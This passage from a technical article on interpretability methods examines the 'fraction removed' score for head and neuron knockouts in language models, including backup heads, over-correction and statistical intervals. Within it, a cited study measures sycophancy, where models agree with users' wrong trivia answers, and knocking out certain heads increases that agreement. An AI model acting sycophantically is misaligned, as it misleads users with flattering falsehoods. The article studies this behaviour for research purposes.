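A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 sets it to the value from the opposite statement.

The dose from zero or mean ablation depends on the neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zeroing it gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past a full swap, and +2 on the false one, an exaggerated version of the normal signal. If the average over the whole dataset is 4.5, mean ablation gives +0.25 and −0.25, respectively. When a pair's two activations are close together, mean ablation can give a very large dose; in the study, its magnitude reached 5.1.

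For each later component r, Ahmad and colleagues hold the core at a given dose and measure how much the margin falls when r takes the value it has on the other statement. A positive result means that r supports the verdict. They find that this contribution follows a nearly straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is r's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ_r is how strongly r responds to the core. One neuron in layer 27 of the Qwen model has own_r = −1.79 and γ_r = −1.16. On the line, its contribution is −2.95 nats in the intact model, −1.79 with a neutral core and −0.63 with a swapped one. Neutralising the core therefore recovers 1.16 nats through this neuron, although the neuron opposes the verdict in all three cases.

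They call components with a negative slope counterweights and those with a positive slope relays. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The table gives the results by model. Its third and fourth columns show the shift in the margin between the true and false statements, in logits. The core share is the fraction of that shift that the swap reverts.

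| Model | Core neurons | Shift, intact | Shift, core swapped | Core share | Later components with a reliable slope | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% | 18 of 20 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% | 17 of 22 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% | 14 of 16 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% | 19 of 23 | 0.65 |

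The core shares come from a dose of −1 on both statements, which reverses the core's signal instead of removing it. If the total responds roughly linearly, removing the signal would revert only about half as much, between 26% and 28%. The 53% figure is therefore not comparable with an N from an ordinary knockout.

The last column shows how well the lines predict contributions at new doses. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, with a median error of at most 9% of each component's range. Straight segments between neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better, and so did a slight curve. The response is smooth and a line describes it fairly well, but the test doesn't show that it is exactly linear. Beyond −1 the response levels off and a line no longer fits.

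The weights also contain evidence that these connections exist before any intervention. Components whose input weights align more closely with what the core writes tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But alignment predicts a component's effect in the intact model about equally well, so the relationship may not be specific to the slope.

Ahmad and colleagues found that layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution for the three neurons they checked, one in each of three models. This is compatible with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because swapping a neuron's value need not reduce the norm of the residual stream, while deleting a head usually does. Ahmad and colleagues say that their bound does not apply to deletion.

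The main experiment covers one task and one answer position. Of the 68 components, 49 are single neurons, and most of the others are single directions within a head's output. The researchers chose all 68 because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "illusion", so the sample would miss a backup component whose weights have no such clear effect on particular words.

### The same test on whole heads

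Ahmad and colleagues also tested whole heads, on the name task in GPT-2 small. They varied the dose on two of the three name movers and measured ten later heads from the published circuit. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest of these slopes, −0.89, was for head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, and was seven times the next largest. Two backup heads showed no reliable response. The other negative name mover responded along a curve that became nearly straight when they also controlled head 7 in layer 10. This suggests that it had been responding to the core largely through that head.

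From this they conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a connection already active in the intact model. That is convincing for the negative name mover, but a negative slope only means that a contribution rises as the core's signal falls, and a backup's contribution would do the same. Some of their counterweights already support the verdict in the intact model. In Mistral, one attention direction goes from about +0.22 with the core intact to +0.30 with it neutral. Gong and colleagues measured a combined contribution of +0.57 nats from the backup heads before the knockout, so as a group those heads were not opposing the answer either.

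The two studies disagree on at least one head, head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues give it as an example of a dormant backup. Its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove all three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope in two heads, including this one. They left the third name mover free to respond and measured the head's total effect instead of its direct contribution, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

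### An experiment that would separate the readings

The experiment would lower the dose on a head in small steps from +1 to 0 and measure every later component's contribution at each step, with the normalisation divisors held fixed. If a component switches on, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. If a component has a standing connection, its contribution should change from the first step, so the slope near +1 should predict the contribution at 0.

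The measurements need to be made on individual prompts. If a backup switches on at a different dose for each prompt, the average over hundreds of prompts could look like a straight line even though no single prompt's response does. The researcher should also knock out each later component in the intact model to see whether the margin rises, falls or stays the same.

Covering all later components matters because Ahmad and colleagues concede that their law doesn't rule out components that are unconnected in the intact model and become active only after damage. Adding up the changes predicted from the early slopes and comparing the total with the measured self-repair would show how much of the repair could come from such components.

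Gong and colleagues have done part of this. They reduced the name movers' output by a quarter at a time and measured how much the margin fell when they also removed a backup head. Averaged over the eight backups, the loss was 0.047 nats with the name movers intact, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 nats as their output was reduced. The loss grew in almost equal steps from the first quarter, which counts against a sudden switch. On average, these heads were already helping a little before any damage, and they helped more as the name movers weakened. Neither reading in its pure form fits these averages, though results for single heads on single prompts might still show some that switch on and others that had been opposing.

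## What a fraction above one means

No head can supply more than the whole of an effect, so an N above one is not a share in the ordinary sense. It means that the knockout carried the effect past zero and reversed its sign, a result known as over-correction. When E_knockout has the opposite sign to E, the formula for N becomes

N = 1 + |E_knockout| / |E|

A score of 1.25 means that the effect left after the knockout is a quarter as large as the original and points the other way. The score alone doesn't show why the effect reversed. Other heads may push against the one removed, the value that replaces the head's output may push the model towards the other answer, the model may favour that answer on any prompt once the head is removed, or the baseline effect may be so small that any disturbance reverses it.

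### Opposing heads left in place

Suppose three heads contribute +2.5, −1.0 and +0.5 nats to an answer's margin, nothing else affects the margin, and removing one head does not change what the others contribute. The baseline effect is then 2.0 nats.

| Heads removed | Effect left (nats) | N |
|---|---|---|
| First (+2.5) | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| Second (−1.0) | 3.0 | −0.50 |
| Third (+0.5) | 1.5 | 0.25 |
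| First and second | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.0 | 1.00 |

When contributions simply add up, N is the total that the removed heads write, divided by E. The first head scores above one because its contribution offsets the 0.5 nats by which the other two together oppose the answer, and also supplies the margin. The three single-head scores sum to 1 only because the second is negative. Removing the second head along with the first lowers the score from 1.25 to 0.75, so a larger knockout can have a smaller N.

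Opposition also shrinks the denominator. If the second head wrote −2.9 nats instead of −1.0, the baseline effect would be 0.1 nats and the first head's score would be 25, even though the first head would still write 2.5 nats.

The same problem arises in mediation analysis, which divides the total effect of a cause into an indirect effect, which runs through an intermediate variable, and a direct effect, which doesn't. The proportion mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Knocking out a head blocks the path through it, so the remaining effect corresponds to the direct effect, and N corresponds to the proportion mediated. When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, which statisticians call inconsistent mediation, the proportion can exceed one or be negative.

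Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, restates this result for AI agents, whose decisions come out of a chain of steps such as searches and tool calls, and credits it to earlier work by MacKinnon and colleagues. If the direct effect opposes the total effect, the ratio is

|indirect| / |total| = 1 + |direct| / |total|

which has the same form as the formula for N above. In Mahale's worked example, an agent retrieves some information and a later step usually acts on it. The retrieval pushes the outcome one way directly and the other way, more strongly, through the later step. Redrawing the retrieval at random changes the outcome by +0.30 on average, made up of −0.10 directly and +0.40 through the later step, so the proportion mediated is 4/3. A step whose whole influence ran through later steps would score exactly 1 and would therefore rank below this one. Mahale had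 planned to use such a ranking in a pre-registered experiment and noticed the flaw before collecting any data.

The two paths can also cancel. In another version of the example they have equal weight, and on about one run in ten they oppose each other exactly. The total effect of the retrieval is then zero, although its direct effect is 0.25, so the ratio is undefined. Similarly, a baseline effect near zero may come from strong heads whose effects cancel, and a researcher who looks only at the total would conclude that there is little to explain.

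A researcher can find opposing heads by knocking out heads one at a time and looking for negative scores. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts all the heads of a model together. It multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to find the gates with which the model best predicts the correct text. It fits the gates twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays high both times, "interfering" if its gate stays low both times, and "irrelevant" if its gate follows the pressure. The interference score is one minus the gate fitted under pressure towards 1, so it is high for a head that the fitting switches off despite that pressure.

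Removing an interfering head should improve performance. Nam and colleagues tested this by switching heads off in order of their scores, and the log-probability of the correct text rose until no interfering heads were left. "Interfering" describes a head's effect on task performance, so it matches "opposing" only when the behaviour under study is a correct answer. If the behaviour is a mistake, a head that interferes with the task may support the behaviour.

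Few heads interfere consistently. Across four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task, between 14% and 59% of heads had a high interference score in at least one of ten fits from different random seeds, but no more than 1.3% had a high score in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. A head that opposes the answer in the intact model may therefore stop opposing it, or oppose it more strongly, after a researcher removes another head.

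### A replacement that carries the opposite signal

N can exceed one even if no head opposes another. In resample ablation, a replacement from a prompt that favours the other answer can push the margin past zero.

Suppose two mirror-image prompts have margins of m and −m for answer A, the model responds linearly, and one head carries the whole signal. The margin is then m × h, where h is the head's output, +1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second.

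| What replaces the head's output | Margin, first prompt | Margin, second prompt | N, margin from zero (first prompt) | N, gap between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | m | −m | – | – |
| The midpoint, h = 0, on both prompts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The opposite output, on the first prompt only | −m | −m | 2 | 1 |
| The opposite output, on both prompts | −m | m | 2 | 2 |

If the researcher measures the margin from zero, E is m and the swap takes it to −m, so

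N = (m − (−m)) / m = 2

If E is the gap between the prompts, it equals m − (−m) = 2m. Swapping the output on the first prompt leaves both margins at −m and the gap at zero, so

N = (2m − 0) / 2m = 1

Swapping on both prompts reverses the gap and brings N back to 2. (On the dose scale that Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu use for neurons, a swap is −1 and a removal is 0.)

A head that carries only a share s of the signal moves the first margin by 2sm when swapped, which gives N = 2s when measured from zero. Any head with more than half of the signal then scores above one. If the prompts are not mirror images and have margins m₁ and m₂, the score is

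N = s(m₁ − m₂) / m₁

In the made-up hint example, the margins are 1.5 and −0.5 nats, so a head that carried the whole shift would score 1.33. If the second prompt favoured answer B by 4.5 nats instead, the same head would score 4. The excess over one comes from the choice of the second prompt, not from any property of the head.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports results that fit this account. The method fine-tunes a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections between its components. To close a connection, Senthil Kumar replaces its signal with the signal from a matched prompt that has a different correct answer. One test closes every connection in the resulting circuit and leaves the rest of the model open. Two of the tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and the last column below measures accuracy from that level.

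| Task | Intact accuracy | Circuit closed | Same number of random connections closed | N for the circuit, measured from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 2.17 |

In the name task, the replacement comes from a sentence where a third person does the giving, so it favours neither candidate name and accuracy falls to about chance. Accuracy falls well below chance in the agreement task, because the replacement comes from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number and so favours the wrong verb.

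Factors other than the replacement may contribute to the reversal. The agreement sentences contain a second noun that differs in number from the subject, as in "the key to the cabinets". If this noun makes the wrong verb more likely through the remaining connections, that effect would survive the knockout, which would be a case of opposing components. Closing random connections also removed half of the above-chance accuracy, so part of the loss isn't specific to the circuit. Replacing the signals with an average over singular and plural subjects would show how much of the reversal comes from the swap.

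### Damage that favours the other answer

A damaged model still produces an answer, often one that is common in its training data or one that it favours regardless of the prompt. If that answer is the competitor, general damage reverses the margin. Suppose the intact model favours A over B by 2.0 nats, and a large knockout makes it favour B by 1.0 nat on every prompt. Then N is 1.5, and it would be about the same for any other set of heads whose removal did as much damage.

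Measuring the gap between two prompts removes this error, because a lean that is the same on both prompts cancels. If the margin is −1.0 on each, the gap is zero and N is 1, so the result no longer looks like over-correction. This still doesn't show that the heads carried the signal, since removing them may have prevented the model from using it.

Pooling the competitors makes reversal by damage more likely. If a model guesses evenly between one chosen letter and 20 others, the log-odds of the chosen letter against all the others combined are −ln 20, or about −3.0 nats. With an intact margin of 6 nats, a complete loss of information would then give

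N = (6 + 3) / 6 = 1.5

The fraction can exceed one even if no head opposes the effect. Saha Roy's scores for removing large sets of heads rise from 1.24 to 1.60, but they use a pooled margin, so a general loss of information could account for some of the excess over one.

A very small baseline effect can produce the same scores without any of these mechanisms. If E is 0.1 nats and removing a head lowers the margin by 0.15 nats, N is 1.5. But the reversed effect is only 0.05 nats, which may be no larger than the effect of removing an arbitrary head.

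### Negative fractions

The simplest explanation for a negative N is that the head opposed the effect, like the second head in the example above, which scored −0.50. N can also be negative because the replacement exaggerates the head's usual signal, later components more than make up for the loss, or general damage to the model favours the behaviour under study.

The sign of the fraction also depends on which behaviour the researcher counts as the effect. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studies sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user who proposes a wrong answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. Pandey looked for heads whose output differs strongly between right and wrong answers, both when a user proposes the answer and when the model judges a statement true or false. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 208 heads ranked near the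 top in both settings. Setting these heads to zero raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%.

| Behaviour in the denominator | Intact | After the knockout | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the wrong answer | 28% | 81% | −1.89 |
| Not agreeing with it | 72% | 19% | 0.74 |
| Not agreeing, measured from 50% | +22 points | −31 points | 2.41 |

All three rows describe the same experiment. The first suggests heads that strongly oppose sycophancy, the second heads that account for about three quarters of the model's resistance to it, and the third an over-correction. The first two scores differ in size because one divides by 28 points and the other by 72. For a behaviour with an intact rate p, the score of its complement is

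N_complement = −N × p / (1 − p)

If the researcher measures a rate from zero, N cannot exceed one, because the rate cannot fall below zero. The knockout turned a model that usually resisted into one that usually agreed, but this reversal counts as over-correction only if the researcher measures from the midpoint.

General damage is a serious rival explanation here, because a broken model might output "yes" to everything. Two of Pandey's results count against it for Gemma. Accuracy at judging statements true or false barely changed, from 69% to 70%, and zeroing other heads with equally large output weights moved the model's preference much less. The table shows how much each knockout changed the difference between the two answers' logits, where an increase corresponds to more agreement in Gemma.

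| Model | Selected heads zeroed | Heads with matching weights | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

In Mistral, zeroing the matched heads produced about two thirds of the shift, so most of the effect may come from removing heads with large weights. A comparison with random heads alone would not have revealed this, because zeroing them had almost no effect.

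Qwen3-8B agreed with the wrong answer every time when intact, and zeroing the selected heads lowered that rate by 61 points. Its N for sycophancy is therefore 0.61, compared with −1.89 in Gemma. In both models, Pandey selected heads by how much their output changes between right and wrong answers. That measure doesn't show which answer the change supports, so the knockout is needed to determine the sign of N.

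Negative scores can also be mistaken for null results. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the selected heads' outputs with their averages gave necessity scores of −5.2% and −20.1%, compared with 0.1% and −3.4% for random heads. Pandey attributes the absence of a positive score to redundancy, meaning that other heads carry the same signal. Redundancy would explain a score near zero, but −20.1% is well below both zero and the score for random heads. The reported p-value of 1.0 suggests a one-sided test for positive scores, which could not have detected an opposing effect.

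### Scores for parts that are kept

Papers on circuits often report a similar-looking ratio from the reverse experiment. The researcher keeps a chosen set of components, ablates all the others, and computes

F = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_intact − m_none)

where m is the margin with only the chosen set kept, with nothing kept, and in the intact model. This ratio, usually called faithfulness, is 1 if the chosen set reproduces the intact margin. If contributions simply add up, F for a set equals N for removing the same set, so keeping only the first of the three heads above gives 1.25. Real models contain interactions, and the two experiments can then give very different results.

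Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report an F of 3.48 for sentences like "After the politician signed the bill", which are ambiguous until the next word arrives because they could continue with a comma or with "was". They used sparse autoencoders to split the activity of the small model Pythia-70M into features and kept the 65 with the largest estimated effects. For a second kind of sentence, such as "The guitarist knew the song", they kept 155 features and obtained an F of 0.20.

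If the effect is measured from m_none, an F of 3.48 is equivalent to an N of 1 − 3.48 = −2.48 for the removed features, which means that on balance they opposed the margin. Hanna and Mueller give this as the likely reason for the high F, and when they lowered the threshold to include more features, F slowly approached 1, though not steadily. Small denominators could also have contributed, because F is an average of ratios for individual sentences and there were only 24 sentences of each kind.

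Senthil Kumar also obtained scores above 1 for some retained circuits and attributes them to the removal of distracting pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the median accuracy was 0.777 for the circuits alone and 0.764 for the original models. A difference this small could just as easily come from the fine-tuning.

Pandey's retained scores show how much a low baseline can inflate F. Pandey ablated every attention head, restored selected heads in order of importance, and divided the highest resulting sycophancy rate by the intact model's rate to get the retained score. In Phi-4, restoring one head gave a rate of 41%, against 1% in the intact model, for a ratio of 41. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads gave 58%, against 32% for the intact model on the prompts used for this test, for a ratio of 1.8. The ratios differ more than twentyfold, but the increases are 40 and 26 percentage points. Pandey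 warns about the small denominator and recommends reporting the change in the rate.

In Gemma, removing the 13 heads increases sycophancy, but keeping only two of them and ablating every other head in the model also results in more sycophancy (58%) than in the intact model. Both results are possible if, for instance, those two heads increase agreement and the other eleven reduce it more strongly. But a model without nearly all its attention heads can hardly process the question, so the 58% may partly reflect a general tendency to answer "yes".

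### Clamping, distance from one and reporting the reversal

A common response is to clamp N, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In the three-head example, this turns 1.25, −0.50 and 0.25 into 1, 0 and 0.25. The first head now seems to supply exactly the whole effect, and the second seems irrelevant, although removing it would increase the effect by half. Clamping also biases averages. If a head does nothing and scores −0.1 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, its average is 0 before clamping and 0.05 after.

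*Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) clamps a ratio with the same form as N to between 0 and 1, but also reports how many values fell outside that range. The networks in the study compress data into a short code and reconstruct the data from it. The researchers change some of the input, hold one layer at its original activity, and calculate how much of the change in the code disappears. They treat out-of-range values as a sign of non-linear interactions because, they argue, a perfectly linear model would always give a ratio between 0 and 1.

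The three-head example is linear but gives both 1.25 and −0.50, so values outside the range 0 to 1 do not imply nonlinearity when parallel paths oppose each other. Roy and colleagues found no out-of-range values in any of their 75 models, but their networks have no connections that bypass a layer. Holding a layer fixed therefore blocks the whole change, and the ratio has to be 1 whether or not the network is linear. In a transformer, the residual stream carries signals past every head, so a count of out-of-range values would be more informative, though it would not identify their cause.

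Mahale rejects clamping because it would make the step that scored 4/3 look the same as one whose influence runs entirely through later steps. Mahale leaves the ratio undefined when the signs oppose, and reports how often this happens. The ratio is also undefined for steps whose total effect falls below a fixed minimum, which Mahale counts separately. In a trial on synthetic data, the rule excluded 80 of 240 steps, all because they had no effect, and raised a rank correlation from 0.698 to 0.855. Exclusion makes sense for a ranking, which needs comparable scores, but it discards the heads whose removal reverses the answer, which may be the most interesting ones.

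Another option is to score the distance from one, |1 − N|, which equals |E_knockout|/|E|. This suits a search for the set of heads whose removal most nearly eliminates the effect, because a reversal can't rank above complete removal. But like Li, Khargonekar and Shen's score, which is one minus this distance, it discards the sign of 1 − N, so removing the first head (N = 1.25) and removing the first two (N = 0.75) tie at 0.25. It works worse with opposite-prompt replacements, because a head that carries the whole signal has an N of 2 when measured from zero and so gets the same distance, 1, as a head that does nothing, whose N is 0.

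Reporting a reversal as an unclamped N together with both effects loses the least information. An example is "2.0 nats before the knockout and −0.5 after it (N = 1.25)". The share of prompts whose effect changed sign is also useful. If a knockout takes half the prompts from 2.0 nats to −2.0 and leaves the other half at 2.0, the average effect is 0 and N is 1, which looks like clean removal even though no prompt lost its effect.

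### Checks that identify the cause

Each cause predicts a different result when the researcher changes one part of the experiment.

| Cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing heads | Remove the suspected opposing heads along with the first head | The reversed effect shrinks or disappears |
| Opposite signal in the replacement | Use an average over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt | N falls by about half |
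| Damage that favours the other answer | Remove matched heads, and measure the gap between prompts as well as the margin from zero | Matched heads also reverse the margin, and the gap shows little or no reversal |
| Small baseline effect | Compare the reversed effect in nats with the effects of matched heads | The reversed effect is no larger than theirs |

The second prediction follows from the linear derivation because the midpoint is half as far from the head's normal output as the opposite output is. It holds only approximately in real models, and a large drop in N after changing the replacement would support the same conclusion.

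As with backup heads, the researcher should knock out the suspected opposing heads in the intact model. If the margin rises, those heads were already lowering it, and the excess over one reflects that existing effect. If the margin stays the same, they began lowering it only after the first knockout, and the excess reflects the model's response to that knockout.

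## How small baseline effects make the fraction unstable

Suppose that removing a head lowers an effect by 0.3 nats. If the baseline effect E is 2.0 nats, N is 0.15. If E is 0.2 nats, N is 1.5, and if E is 0.05 nats, N is 6. The head changes the output by the same amount each time, but a reader who saw only the scores would think its contribution varied widely.

When the baseline effect E is close to zero on a single prompt, dividing by it gives an extreme score even if the researcher knows the numerator and E exactly. The average E over a set of prompts is only an estimate, and if it is small, the researcher may not know its size to within a factor of two, or even its sign.

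### Dividing by a small effect on one prompt

An N of 6 correctly describes a prompt on which the effect is 0.05 nats with the head in place and −0.25 nats without it. It isn't sampling error, because a forward pass involves no random draws. But N is extremely sensitive to E when E is small. With the loss fixed at 0.3 nats, raising E from 0.05 to 0.06 nats lowers N from 6 to 5, while raising E from 2.00 to 2.01 lowers N only from 0.150 to 0.149. Changing a word in the prompt can easily move a margin by 0.01 nats.

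Rounding also matters at this scale. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range can differ by 0 or 0.125 but not by 0.05. The result can also depend on which other prompts are in the same batch. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 completions of one prompt, without random sampling, produced 80 different texts for this reason. Running the intact model twice with different batch sizes shows how much E varies from such causes, and there is no point in dividing by an effect smaller than that variation.

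The denominator can be small even when the behaviour is strong. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) block attention to one part of a grid puzzle, five layers at a time. They divide the resulting change in the correct answer's log-probability per token by the size of that log-probability in the intact model, which is close to zero when the model is confident. A fall of 0.04 nats is a 400% change from −0.01 but a 2% change from −2.00. The most confident model can therefore show the largest percentage changes, so Nishat and colleagues compare the three model families only by the direction of the change and the layers where it occurs.

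### Uncertainty in the average effect

Let D be the average loss in nats after the knockout, so that N = D/E. Both averages would come out slightly different on another sample of prompts. Their standard errors, s_D and s_E, measure by how much, and c is the covariance of the two averages, which is often positive because both come from the same prompts. The usual approximation, the delta method, treats the ratio as if it were linear near the estimate:

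SE(N)² ≈ (s_D² − 2Nc + N²s_E²) / E²

A 95% interval is then N ± 1.96 × SE(N). This works when E is many standard errors from zero. Closer to zero, the interval should not be symmetric, because N doubles if the true E is half the estimate but falls by only a third if the true E is 1.5 times the estimate.

Fieller's method avoids the approximation. If the true fraction is n, then D − nE should be zero apart from sampling error. The interval consists of every n that passes this test:

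(D − nE)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_D² − 2nc + n²s_E²)

The table applies both methods to the opening example. It assumes standard errors of 0.05 nats for D and 0.07 nats for E, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. These values are invented but typical for 100 prompts.

| E (nats) | E in standard errors | N | Delta-method interval | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 28.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
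| 0.20 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.61 to 2.4 | 0.92 to 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 6 | −9.6 to 22 | below −2.8 or above 1.8 |

With E at 0.05 nats, Fieller's method gives an interval in two pieces, one extending to positive infinity and the other to negative infinity. This is correct because the loss D, at 0.3 nats, is clearly positive, while E could be slightly above or below zero. N must then be either large and positive or large and negative, so only the values in between are excluded. If D were also close to zero, the interval could include every number.

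The interval for N is unbounded whenever E is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, meaning that E is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. With every term of the inequality moved to the left-hand side, the coefficient of n² is E² − 1.96²s_E². If it is negative, any sufficiently large n satisfies the inequality. Even when E is significant, the fraction can be too imprecise to be useful. With E at 0.20 nats, the effect is significant, but N could be anything from about 1 to 4.

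The standard errors also have to be based on the number of independent observations. Floro and Benedetto have 847 pairs of prompts about cultural binding, but many pairs share one of the 66 cultural items, so they average within each item and treat the averages as 66 observations. Treating all 847 pairs as independent could make the baseline look more precise than it is.

### How large the effect has to be

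Medical statisticians met the same problem with surrogate endpoints, early measurements that might stand in for a disease that takes years to appear. To estimate how much of a treatment's effect on the disease goes through the early measurement, *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) calculates one minus the ratio of the effect after adjusting for that measurement to the unadjusted effect. This has the same form as N, with statistical adjustment in place of a knockout.

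Freedman and colleagues use the example of a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men. The drug lowered the log-odds of a heart attack or death from coronary disease by 0.261, with a standard error of 0.122. After adjustment for each man's cholesterol level one year into the trial, the reduction was 0.131. Cholesterol therefore seems to explain about half of the drug's effect (0.498), but the Fieller interval for this fraction runs from 0.07 to 5.91. They call this interval too wide to be useful.

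The delta-method formula above gives an interval of −0.12 to 1.12 for the same figures. This interval is more misleading, though it looks more sensible, because it includes zero even though the reduction from 0.261 to 0.131 is 2.3 standard errors from zero, and it excludes most of the high values consistent with the data.

The drug's unadjusted effect was only 2.1 standard errors from zero. Freedman and colleagues conclude that a reasonably precise estimate of the fraction needs an unadjusted effect at least four standard errors from zero. They base this on the chance that the lower end of the interval will exceed a chosen fraction when the true fraction is 1. The table gives that chance for a correlation of 0.9 between the adjusted and unadjusted effects, about the correlation they found in the trial.

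| Claim to be supported | Effect of 2 standard errors | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of the effect | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| At least three quarters | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

An effect of four standard errors is usually enough to support "at least half" but not "at least three quarters". By their formula, a 90% chance of supporting "at least three quarters" requires an effect of about ten standard errors. If the correlation between E and E_knockout is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the 0.92 chance in the table drops to 0.64. A knockout that removes an effect completely may also remove much of the variation between prompts that E and E_knockout share, so the lower correlation could be more realistic for heads.

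The threshold also applies to attention heads because it follows from the arithmetic of ratios. Researchers who study heads can meet it more easily, since writing another thousand prompts takes far less work than recruiting another thousand patients.

One can check by simulation whether an approximate interval is good enough in a particular setting. MacKinnon, Warsi and Dwyer (1995) did this in *A Simulation Study of Mediated Effect Measures* for the proportion mediated, the counterpart of N in mediation analysis. They generated 500 data sets at each of eight sample sizes, starting at 10 observations, and compared the approximate standard errors with the actual spread of the estimates. Someone with several thousand prompts could run a similar check by repeatedly drawing 100 of them and measuring how much N varies.

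Another response is to change the denominator. In *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues found that standardised measures, such as the indirect effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, were less biased and more efficient than the proportion mediated. For a head, this would mean dividing D by the standard deviation of the margin across prompts, which doesn't shrink to zero when positive and negative effects cancel. The result compares the head's effect with the ordinary variation in the model's answers, but it no longer gives the share of the behaviour that depends on the head, which is what most people want from N.

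### Averaging the ratios or dividing the averages

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write "logit difference recovered", the score that Wang and colleagues used for indirect object identification, as the margin after ablation divided by the intact margin, times 100. If the same components are ablated, this equals 100 × (1 − N). The formula is for a single prompt x. With many prompts, a researcher can average the margins and then divide, or divide on each prompt and then take the mean or median of the ratios. Miller and colleagues conclude that circuit scores depend on researchers' methods as well as on the circuit, and the way of averaging can matter as much as any other choice.

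The five invented prompts below include one on which the intact model leans very slightly the wrong way.

| Prompt | E (nats) | Loss after the knockout (nats) | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −3.00 |

The mean of the ratios is −0.41, which suggests that the head opposes the effect, although removing it lowered the margin on every prompt. The median of the ratios is 0.20, and the ratio of the means is 0.27. If E on prompt 5 were 0.1 instead of −0.1, the mean of the ratios would rise to 0.79, while the median would be 0.25 and the ratio of the means would be 0.26.

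Adding more prompts doesn't necessarily stabilize the mean of the ratios. If the baseline effect E is spread continuously across zero, a larger sample contains more prompts on which E is almost exactly zero. Some of these produce larger ratios than any before, so in theory the mean may never converge.

The ratio of the means is more stable because it weights the prompts by their effects:

D/E = Σ wᵢNᵢ, where wᵢ = Eᵢ / ΣEᵢ

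Prompt 1 has a weight of 0.41 and prompt 5 a weight of −0.01, so prompt 5's extreme ratio hardly counts. The intervals above apply to this ratio of the means, and Floro and Benedetto's percentages are calculated the same way. Because of the weighting, the score mainly describes the prompts with the largest effects. On the five pairs about the Holi festival, the shift in the instruction-tuned Mistral is 6.00 nats, and the knockout removes 34.2% of it, compared with 23.5% overall. An item with a shift this large counts for more than one with a shift of 1 nat.

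Averaging the effects before dividing fails when large effects have opposite signs. If a hint moves half of the prompts by 2 nats towards A and the other half by 2 nats towards B, the average effect E is zero, even though each prompt's own ratio has a denominator of 2 nats in size. The researcher can prevent this by measuring each effect towards the answer that the hint names.

The median of the ratios describes a typical prompt, and a few extreme ratios barely change it. Saha Roy takes the median over patients' traces for this reason. But the median can also miss a real effect. If a head removes 80% of the effect on two fifths of the prompts and nothing on the others, its median is 0. If the ratio of the means and the median are far apart, either the head matters only on some prompts or the fraction it removes depends on the size of the effect. A histogram of the losses in nats will usually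 show which.

### A precise measurement of a very small effect

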